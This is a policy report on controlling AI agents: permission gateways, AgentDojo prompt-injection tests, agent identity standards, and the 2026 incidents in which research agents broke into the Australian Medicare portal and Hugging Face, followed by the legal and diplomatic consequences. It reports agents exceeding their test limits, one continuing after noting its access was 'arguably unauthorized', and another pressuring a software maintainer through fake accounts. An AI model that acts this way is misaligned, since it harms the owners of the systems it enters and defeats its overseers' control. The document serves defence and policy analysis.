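- Code execution: the agent can't run programs, or runs them in an isolated environment without access to the shop's files.
- Network access: the agent's machine can connect only to addresses that its task requires.
- Credentials: the agent never holds a key that allows refunds. A separate program can keep the keys and add one to a request only after the gateway has approved it.

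These limits make some agents much less useful. An agent that answers emails can manage without a command line, but one that writes software can't. The limits also don't restrict what people do at an agent's request. The shop's agent could email a colleague to ask for the refund, and the colleague might make it.

### What the Model Context Protocol checks

The optional authorisation system of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on OAuth, the standard behind the windows where people approve an app's access to their account. Each token works at only one server, as the calendar token did in the trip example, and a server must not pass on tokens meant for other servers. A malicious weather tool that receives the agent's token therefore shouldn't be able to use it to read the shop's orders. However, this protection depends on whether the system that issues the tokens supports it (Model Context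 Protocol, 2026).

If a server refuses a refund because the token only permits reading, software acting for a user should request a broader token that keeps its existing permissions. A busy employee might then see a prompt to approve refunds and agree. The refusal is final only if the employee or the token issuer declines. An agent on a long task can gradually collect permissions this way.

The protocol's July 2026 revision mostly clarified which token issuer is responsible for which server. It added no fundamentally new ideas about authorisation, according to Tabata (2026) in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. The server can check that a token is genuine, is meant for it and covers the request, but the token doesn't show whether the agent is following the user's wishes or an instruction hidden in an email. Tool servers that run on the user's own computer don't use this system. Under the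 specification, they should take their credentials from the computer's settings, which an agent with a command line may be able to read.

Agents can also find tools through MCP's official catalogue, which is still in preview. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that a publisher has to prove control of a GitHub account or a web domain, so only the owner of example.com can list a tool under that name. The registry relies on the services that host the code and the marketplaces that copy its listings to scan the code, though its maintainers can remove malicious tools.

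Proof of ownership doesn't show what a tool will do after its next update. Kodathala cites an email tool called postmark-mcp, whose publisher released 15 clean versions before adding code that stole emails. The ownership check has also failed. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that versions of the registry before 1.7.9 skipped one check when an outside service was too busy to answer. Publishers could then attach their own names to software they didn't control. A state that licensed tools through such a registry would know who published each tool, but it would have to inspect every version to know what the tool did.

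### Tests of permissions outside the model

Researchers have mostly used a set of tests called AgentDojo to measure how well such controls work. It gives an agent everyday tasks in four settings (banking, the chat app Slack, travel and office work) and hides malicious instructions in the results of its tool calls. Researchers count how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

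Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested a policy that restricts which tools an agent can call and with what arguments, and that can change during the task. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An ordinary program then checks whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that wouldn't take effect at once, but somebody has to approve the others. For example, once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy can be narrowed to allow messages only to that name without approval, but changing it to allow emails requires approval.

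On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues got this result while automatically approving every policy change, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policy and its changes, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so an employee would see few requests. A simpler defence, which chose a list of tools for each task but ignored the arguments passed to them, stopped fewer attacks and blocked more useful work.

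*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses harmful combinations of permitted actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send emails, but it shouldn't email the files to a stranger. Muruaga's system tracks what the agent has done in a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. It also checks whether each action fits the task.

Muruaga's test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the defence, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The success rate of attacks that changed records, such as calendar entries or scheduled payments, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Because the attack doesn't depend on fooling the model, a better model wouldn't change these results much.

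The share of users' tasks that the agent completed also fell, by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. Muruaga also ran Progent with hand-written policies on the same model. In Muruaga's runs, the agent completed about 59% or 60% of the banking tasks with either system and about 69% with no defense. Progent's better result in its own paper may therefore depend partly on the model and policies used.

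Muruaga's results also depend on how complete the list of forbidden combinations is. In another set of tests, removing one pair from the list raised successful data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The system also missed 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action. If the shoe shop allowed refunds, for example, the system couldn't tell a refund to an honest customer from one to a fraudster. The shop would also need rules on the order, the amount and the recipient.

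CaMeL, a design for agents with ordinary tools, splits the work between two models. The first writes the whole plan before it sees any outside content. The second reads emails and web pages but can't change the plan. Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to them. The planning model had to anticipate every pop-up and login page without seeing the screen, so a typical plan contained about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in the AgentDojo benchmark.

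An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can still mislead the agent within it. If the plan includes closing a cookie notice, for instance, a fake notice in an advertisement can send the agent to a malicious website. The agent also kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

| Test | Control | Effect on attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Rules on tools and arguments | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | 6% of policy changes need approval |
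| Muruaga | Limits on combinations of actions and on the task | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0% | 8.6 to 13.9 points fewer tasks completed, and experts write rules for each setting |
| Meng and colleagues | Rules on a browser's web requests | Blocked all 12 scripted attacks on the software site GitLab | Pages took 7.25% to 15% longer, and each site needs a sitemap |
| Foerster and colleagues | A plan made before the agent sees the screen | Attackers can't add steps but can mislead the agent within the plan | The agent kept at most 57% of normal performance |

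Meng and colleagues' result is less impressive than it looks, because they tested only actions that the policy explicitly forbade. Getting the policy right was harder. They asked three models to choose the rules for 32 shopping tasks that included details such as a spending limit, and the models got both the rules and the details right in 81% to 97% of cases. A shopper who asks for shoes under €50 might therefore get a policy without the limit. None of these four tests took place in a working business, where attackers can keep trying and employees get tired of approving requests.

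These checks take little computing time. Muruaga's took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. Most of the effort goes into writing the rules, keeping them up to date and dealing with useful actions that they block. Kodathala's gateway, for example, blocked all seven harmful calls in a small banking test but also stopped a legitimate payment to a new recipient.

### How a shop can recognise an agent

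The shop can configure its own agent, but not the agents its customers send. To apply a rule to those, the shop would have to know that a visitor is an agent, which company runs it and which customer it acts for.

Browsers' user-agent strings are easy to fake, and internet addresses aren't much better, because cloud companies rent the same ones to many customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a stronger method, known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at the internet company Cloudflare and Major at Google, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is discussing their draft. It works as follows:

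1. The company behind the agent publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. As Meunier and Major point out, it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether a customer authorised it. The shop can use the address to recognise an agent it has dealt with before and allow, limit or block it, but an operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address.

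In its simplest form, the signature covers the name of the website but not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who captured it could attach it to a different request to the same website until it expired, and the draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. An agent can sign more of the request, but it doesn't have to include the part where a refund form would normally put the amount.

A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would let the operator publish a card with the agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier wrote it at Cloudflare and Amazon, and Amazon has complained that Meta's Muse doesn't identify itself. The operator fills in the card, so the shop would still have to decide whether to believe the stated purpose.

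The shop needs a delegation token to know which customer an agent represents. Zhou and Zhang describe proposals that link a user, an agent and a set of permissions through existing login systems, and Muruaga cites one by South and colleagues that extends OAuth. Such a token could confirm that a customer lets a particular assistant read the status of one order until Friday. Existing standards also provide a way to record when the assistant passes the job to another agent.

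Recording the chain doesn't by itself limit what each agent may do. In Muruaga's system, each agent gets only the permissions that the previous agent had and its own role allows, and all earlier prohibitions still apply. Somebody also has to check what the agent does with the token. Kodathala compared three designs on nine past incidents. The design that relied on delegation tokens stopped none, the one that used rules on arguments stopped four, and Kodathala's own gateway stopped all nine. The comparison may favour the gateway because Kodathala ran it, but a valid token clearly doesn't make every request safe.

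*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project on agent identity at the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute. The paper covers how organisations should identify and control agents that can enter their systems, and suggests adapting the systems they already use for staff and software, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre develops example designs that companies may copy, so its work won't require anyone to identify an agent.

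All these methods help a website recognise agents whose operators want them to be recognised. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator chose not to sign. This also makes it hard to measure how many operators are honest, because a website can count the agents that identify themselves but not the ones it has mistaken for people.

Screen-operating agents are especially hard to detect when they run on the customer's own computer, because an online shop sees a normal browser and the customer's usual internet connection and login. The shop can look for unusually fast or regular clicks, but an agent can slow down and vary them, and the check may also flag people with disabilities who use software that clicks for them. An agent running in a data centre is easier to detect because few customers connect from one.

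### Which rules a state can check

A state can make any of these controls compulsory, but it can't check all of them in the same way.

| Type of rule | Examples | How a state could find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Can be checked from outside | An order system must refuse refunds without the right permission. A phone must ask before an agent reads the screen. A tool registry must verify its publishers. | Buy the product or open an account, and try it |
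| Needs the operator's cooperation | A company must check every tool call, keep logs, get a person's approval for refunds and keep its agents away from certain passwords. | Inspect the company's systems and records |
| Fails against open-weight models on private machines | Every agent must sign its requests or carry a registered identity. Every model must refuse certain tasks. Only certain people may use a model. | Investigate after somebody reports harm |

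An inspector can check the first type without the company's help, for example by connecting a test agent to the shoe shop with a read-only token and asking for a refund. China's licence tests for phones are similar, since a laboratory can try the phone before it goes on sale. The result holds only for the version the inspector tried.

Rules about a company's own agents are harder to check, because the inspector depends on what the company provides. The shop might present a gateway log that looks perfect but leaves out everything the agent did through the browser. An inspector could compare the log with the order system's list of refunds. Any refund missing from the log would deserve a closer look, though an employee might have issued it. This comparison is more reliable if the refund records come from another company, such as the bank.

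Rules of the last type can still work for large AI companies, which have a business to lose and can be inspected by a regulator. They fail against someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because that person can remove the model's safeguards and the software that signs requests, and can ignore the duty to register. China's identity codes fail in the same way if the user installs an agent without one.

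The shop's own checks still apply to these agents. If a customer's account can't issue refunds, a downloaded model using that account can't issue them either, unless it finds a security flaw. A state worried about private agents may therefore achieve more by regulating what shops, banks and public offices accept than by regulating the agents.

Technical access controls help less when an agent has the login of someone who is allowed to take the action. For example, a customer is allowed to request a refund, but the shop can't tell whether the customer or an agent filled in the form. The shop could first send a code to the customer's phone, but an assistant built into the phone may be able to read it. For large refunds, an employee might call the customer. Those calls would take a small shop a lot of time, and honest customers would wait longer for their money.

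## Agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The agency that runs the portal learned of it almost three months later. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. No person ordered either intrusion, so it is hard to apply laws that require intent.

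### Confirmed and alleged intrusions

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the July intrusion. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents went beyond the limits of the tests and entered other organisations' systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some of it into a public dataset. The research groups METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour.

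Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected it to the intrusion the next day and announced this publicly on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

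OpenAI had an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet in tests that didn't allow it. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the team's finding was, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI has since found that its agents also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests.

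Anthropic's agents also reached outside systems during testing in 2026, according to the Biometric Update article on agent identity cited earlier. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face intrusion. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the company found no similar cases on Australian sites.

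In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute's paper, says no harm resulted.

The evidence on other cases is weaker. In May somebody attacked RubyGems, a registry of software packages, which had to stop accepting new users for a time. Independent researchers later blamed OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a label is easy to fake, and OpenAI says it is investigating. The law firm also cites reports of attempted hacks of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission,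 but reports of attempts do not establish that agents entered either body's systems.

### The Australian agencies

The agent in the Australian case was doing ordinary research into how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble getting the figures, and it found a way to non-public material at the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by Services Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement, which says the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

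That statement differs from OpenAI's first email to Services Australia, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In it, the company's security team said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Investigators may have found more in the following weeks. The difference mattered to the agency because stolen credentials have to be replaced at once.

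OpenAI's agents also visited three other public bodies. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called those visits "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to OpenAI's later statement, however, the crime statistics office of New South Wales returned configuration details and logs to the agent as well as public figures, and it is unclear how much of the material in Victoria's health reporting system should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public already.

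### Who knew, and who had to tell

The documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, together with the earlier announcements, give this sequence in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am | Apparently nobody |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI finds the access while reviewing old test runs | OpenAI's security team |
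| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for reporting security flaws | Still only OpenAI, because nobody reads the email that day |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 14–15 September | The agency investigates and confirms the flaw | The agency's security chief and other technology executives |
| About 19 September | The news leaves the agency | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
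| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident in New York | The public |
| 10 November | The government accepts the 18 recommendations of a rapid review | The public, though not the review's findings |

Nobody could have given a warning in June, because OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done and Services Australia had apparently not noticed that it had entered an old system. OpenAI found out on 12 August and took about a month to write to the government. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the government heard. The article doesn't show that Altman knew about the portal at the time.

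It is hard to find a law that required OpenAI to report the incident. Australia's data breach scheme requires only the organisation that holds the personal information to notify, and only where a breach is likely to cause serious harm. OpenAI didn't run the portal, and no personal details seem to have left it. The company emailed the address provided, as security researchers customarily do when they find a flaw in somebody else's website. That custom suits an outsider who has only noticed a flaw, but OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw to enter the portal.

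The government also lost time, as the prime minister's office first heard of the report nine days after the email. Some of the delay came from checking whether the report was true, which is reasonable when anyone can write to the inbox. An email to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, would probably have been passed on faster.

OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026. It has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and now monitors tests in real time. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry in October that this had let OpenAI warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of improper access. He also said the company would support a mandatory disclosure scheme.

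### The reporting duty Australia is planning

Recommendation 3 of Australia's AI review asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese went further on 10 November, saying the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia "will make it mandatory". The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, with a new AI safety regulator to enforce it.

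The government has not published the review's findings. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. So outsiders can't check whether the review attributed the delay mainly to OpenAI or partly to the agency's inbox.

A reporting duty needs a deadline, but a day or two after an incident a company may know only that something odd happened, as the change in OpenAI's account of the credentials suggests. Still, a flaw in a live website is dangerous until someone repairs it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about 10 hours. At that speed, a first warning within a day is more useful than a polished report after a month, even if the warning contains a few mistakes.

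Companies may also hide incidents if a report leads straight to a fine. A parliamentary committee therefore recommended barring regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate on their own and penalise what they find. The committee also wants independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", which would make incidents harder to hide. None of its 46 recommendations changes the law by itself.

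### A crime without a person who meant it

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes accessing restricted data an offence only if the person intends to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised. The US hacking law at issue in Amazon's suit also requires intentional access. The OpenAI employee who started the run that ended in the Medicare portal wanted published statistics about skin medicines. The agent, which can't be a defendant, chose the portal and how to get in.

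During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its logged reasoning and then continued. No employee read those words at the time. If a human hacker had written them, they would help a prosecutor prove that the hacker knew the access was unauthorized, but here they only show what the model wrote.

A prosecutor might still try to prove the company's intention. The Code treats a company as intending an act if it authorised or permitted the act, even tacitly, and a corporate culture that tolerated law-breaking can be enough. OpenAI says it had not authorised the access. The warning in late May might help a prosecutor because it came before the Australian intrusion, but it concerned agents getting onto the internet and wouldn't prove that anyone expected them to break into a government website.

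Nobody has tested the argument. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but when journalists asked Prime Minister Albanese whether that was why OpenAI had avoided charges, he didn't answer directly.

The review's eighth recommendation, which would avoid the question of intention, asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm." Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. Businesses and courts have had years to work out what good anti-bribery procedures look like,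 but they have much less experience with procedures for agents that search the internet by the thousand.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the hacking law to two groups, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

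- Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
- Developers would be liable, in criminal and civil law, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could also go to court to stop either group from committing such offences.

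The main change in Hawley's plan is that a prosecutor would no longer have to prove that somebody intended to enter the computer. It would be enough to prove that an operator knowingly ran the agent and that there was recklessness. Software can't be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would presumably examine how the operator deployed it. Hawley described the plan that way in an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he wrote of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way".

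OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case. It was measuring how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny having reason to know they might. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the missed warning in May would count against it. The Australian case would be harder to decide, because the agent was doing research and caused little damage. But the hacking law covers foreign computers whose use affects US commerce or communication, and it counts the cost of investigating an intrusion as a loss.

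A side effect of the bill's test is that a developer that tests thoroughly for hacking ability produces evidence of its own knowledge, while a careless one has less on file. The phrase "had reason to know" only reduces this problem, because prosecutors would still have to show what a company should have found. The bill could also be hard on people who publish open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

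Hawley argues that liability would make companies take more care in training, and compares agents with other products whose makers pay for the harm the products cause. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the White House and much of the industry prefer voluntary commitments. President Trump has argued that new restrictions could hold back American technology. At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected to the voluntary approach, saying that companies could simply stop being "morally bound". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of the Republican party, which makes quick passage unlikely.

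Chris Painter, the president of METR, made a more modest request to the senators, that companies and the government publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work. A liability rule may discourage companies from doing so, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to say little.

Meanwhile, contracts are shifting the cost of AI mistakes to business customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now tells these customers that they are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can decide which of the two companies pays a victim, but it can't transfer criminal guilt. As of 9 November, the bill had not passed. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

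### When a company's act counts as a state's

An agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, had entered an Australian government computer. Australia might have had a complaint against the United States, but only if international law treated OpenAI's act as an act of the American state.

Under the standard rules, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a private company's act counts as the state's if the company was exercising governmental powers that the law had given it, if the state instructed, directed or controlled the act, or if the state later adopted the act as its own. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court held that this alone didn't make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because it hadn't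 controlled the operations in which the abuses happened.

The Australian intrusion was a private act, since no public account suggests that an American official knew about OpenAI's statistics task, let alone directed it. Government contracts with the company, or general support for the AI industry, would fall well short of the *Nicaragua* test.

The British test differs because the AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its acts are the United Kingdom's acts. Under the same articles, a state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they exceed their instructions. It would be odd if a state could escape responsibility because software run by its officials exceeded those instructions. Unlike most computer crime, state responsibility doesn't generally require intention. But the state must have breached a duty to another state, and a harmless attempt on a private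 software project may not be such a breach.

### What the United States owed Australia

A state can also be at fault for what it lets others do. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it didn't find that Albania had laid them. The duty of due diligence comes from this ruling. Under it, a state may not knowingly let people use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

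States disagree about how far the duty applies to computers. The Netherlands and Germany, for example, treat it as binding law. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN included a similar rule in a list of voluntary norms, and the United States has not accepted that the duty is more than a voluntary norm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, treats the duty as binding but limits it to activity with serious adverse consequences for the other state.

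In 2017, Australia published its own view that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful act from its territory if it knows about the act and can stop it. On that test, the United States did nothing wrong in June, because the intrusion seems to have lasted about an hour and even OpenAI didn't know about it until August. Albanese also called the intrusion's direct implications minor, so it would hardly meet the *Tallinn Manual*'s threshold.

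The case would be stronger if something similar happened now, because the American government has known since July that agents under test can get into other people's systems. That knowledge is still much less specific than in *Corfu Channel*, which concerned particular mines. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), an environmental case, the same court went further and said that states must make rules for private operators and enforce them with some vigilance. If states applied that standard to AI, the United States might have to supervise how its companies run such tests. States have not agreed to apply it, and the UN experts wrote in 2021 that nobody expects a state to monitor all the computer activity on its territory.

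Due diligence also does not clearly oblige a government to pass on a warning once an intrusion is over. A government could send such a warning through the points of contact that states name for one another in cyber incidents, but OpenAI is not a state and wrote to Services Australia directly.

### Whether entry alone violates sovereignty

If an American intelligence agency had run the same agent, the act would be the state's, but states would still disagree about whether it had broken a rule.

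France said in 2019 that a cyberattack by another state on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty. The African Union said in 2024 that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another country is unlawful. Germany considers the effects, and has said that negligible physical effects or minor disruption don't violate sovereignty. The United Kingdom has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle, with no separate rule against entering foreign computers. In its view, entry is unlawful if it amounts to forbidden intervention, which means coercing another state in matters that state has a right to decide, such as its elections.

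Espionage probably explains much of the disagreement. International law has no general ban on spying, and states with capable intelligence services routinely enter foreign networks. A rule against mere entry would make much of that work unlawful. States that are targeted more often than they intrude on others have less to lose from such a rule, and it would spare them from having to prove damage when a careful intruder has left no trace of it.

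On the French or African view, the hypothetical agency would have violated Australia's sovereignty as soon as its agent entered the closed part of the portal. On the German view it probably wouldn't have, since the agent copied statistics and wrote some files without disrupting the service. On the British view there was no breach because there was no coercion. The real agent belonged to a company, so all these views lead to the same result, and Albanese took Australia's complaint to Altman.

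## Confidence-building measures between states in cyberspace

Australia and the United States are allies, so there was little risk that the Australian government would treat the intrusion into the Medicare portal as an American attack. A similar accident between rivals could be more dangerous. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's records, Chinese officials would see commands, copied passwords and an American internet address, and would have to guess whether a company or an intelligence agency was responsible.

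Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps states take to share information or communicate with each other to lower the risk of misunderstanding and conflict. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum of 57 states, has adopted 16 such measures for cyberspace, and the United Nations has adopted eight. None of the 24 mentions AI agents or their access to tools, but states could still use several of them after an AI agent breaks into a system, because they apply to cyber incidents in general.

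### From a hotline to troop inspections

The idea of confidence-building measures comes from the Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line between their leaders, to reduce the risk that an accident or a misunderstanding would start a nuclear war. They used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

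In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, 35 states agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The arrangement was voluntary, and no state could demand to observe another's manoeuvres.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 introduced a stronger military form of confidence-building measures, called confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs). States now had to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or more 42 days ahead. A state that doubted a neighbour's compliance could demand an inspection, and the neighbour had to accept up to three a year. Inspectors could then check on site whether the number of troops matched the announcement. The Vienna Document of 1990 added yearly exchanges of military information.

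Cyber confidence-building measures (CBMs) follow the older, voluntary model, and none includes inspections. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil 2025), a study for the think tank interface, gives several reasons. Anyone can copy malware and send it around the world in seconds, so there is nothing to count. States don't agree on what a cyberweapon is, and attackers, defenders and intelligence services use many of the same programs. Inspectors would also need access to national networks, which could reveal their weak points. Some attackers use no malware, only the victim's own administration software.

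States have accepted intrusive checks in other areas, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. Pleil suspects that cyberspace lacks comparable checks because states lack political will as well as practical methods.

An AI agent would be even harder to inspect. The same model with the same command-line access can repair a network or break into it, depending on its instructions, and its operator can change those in a minute.

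### The OSCE's 16 measures

The OSCE, which grew out of the Helsinki process, includes the United States, Russia and almost all of Europe, but not China or Australia. It adopted 11 confidence-building measures for cyberspace in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. The measures are not legally binding, but all 57 members made a political commitment to follow them, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. A state that ignores them can't be sued, but it damages its reputation.

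| Purpose | Measures | What states agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1, 7, 9 | Share their views of cyber threats, their strategies and policies, and the terms they use |
| Crisis communication | 3, 8, 10, 13 | Consult about incidents, name contact points, use the OSCE's own network, and practise with protected channels |
| Preparedness | 2, 4, 6 | Help national cyber bodies work together, report on how they keep the internet open and secure, and have laws that let police exchange information quickly |
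| Regular cooperation | 5, 11, 12 | Use the OSCE as a forum, meet at least three times a year, and hold workshops |
| Work with companies and infrastructure operators | 14, 15, 16 | Promote partnerships with business, cooperate on critical infrastructure, and encourage people to report software flaws |

The four communication measures are the most useful when an AI agent breaks into a system, and they work together. Suppose a Finnish power company finds an intruder, and the traces lead to another OSCE country. Measure 8 gives Finland the name of an official there. Measure 10 provides a network that links the capitals. Under measure 13, states have agreed on nine message templates, including one for requesting information and one for expressing concern. Measure 3 then provides for consultations between the two governments.

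The other government might reply that it knows nothing and will ask its companies. Finland doesn't have to accuse anyone in public or reveal how it traced the intruder. Asking privately works well for an intrusion by an AI agent, because the government being asked may know as little about it as the one asking.

### The UN's directory of contact points

In May 2024, after more than a decade of discussion, the UN opened a worldwide directory in which each state can name a technical contact, a diplomatic contact or both for cyber incidents. The directory is one of eight UN confidence-building measures. The other seven cover dialogue between states, sharing national strategies, developing further measures together, training, helping states with less expertise, protecting critical infrastructure, and partnering with companies.

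The directory is a protected website that lists names and numbers but doesn't carry messages. To ask about an incident, an official calls or emails the contact in the other country, describes what happened, requests information and says how urgent it is. The contact answers at once if possible, or otherwise promises to look into it and estimates how long that will take. The two then agree on a channel for the rest of the conversation.

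By mid-2025 about 120 states had named roughly 300 contacts, up from 92 states a year earlier. Twice a year the UN's disarmament office sends every contact a test message and asks for confirmation within 48 hours. In 2024, only 60–70% replied. A state with an urgent question might therefore wait two days and get no reply.

### How far states carry the measures out

Pleil examined six organisations using official documents, media reports and expert interviews. The study sorts each measure into one of four classes: not implemented, implemented but not widely, widely implemented, or too little data. It covers what states do, because nobody can calculate how many conflicts the measures have prevented.

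Pleil judges that states widely implement 11 of the OSCE's 16 measures, that fewer states have taken up another four, and that there is too little data on the last one. These figures overstate the measures' influence, because states would have done some of these things anyway. Measure 6 rates well largely because 85% of OSCE states have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Pleil credits Measure 15 because 35 of the 57 states have or are developing a scale for the severity of cyber incidents, in many cases under EU law. Pleil points this out and calls such cases implicit implementation.

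The contact points are a more solid achievement. About 60% of OSCE states had named a contact point in 2015, and all but one now have. States also use them. Kazakhstan asked another country for information during an incident, the Czech Republic warned others about attacks on hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Germany has passed on details of major incidents since May 2022.

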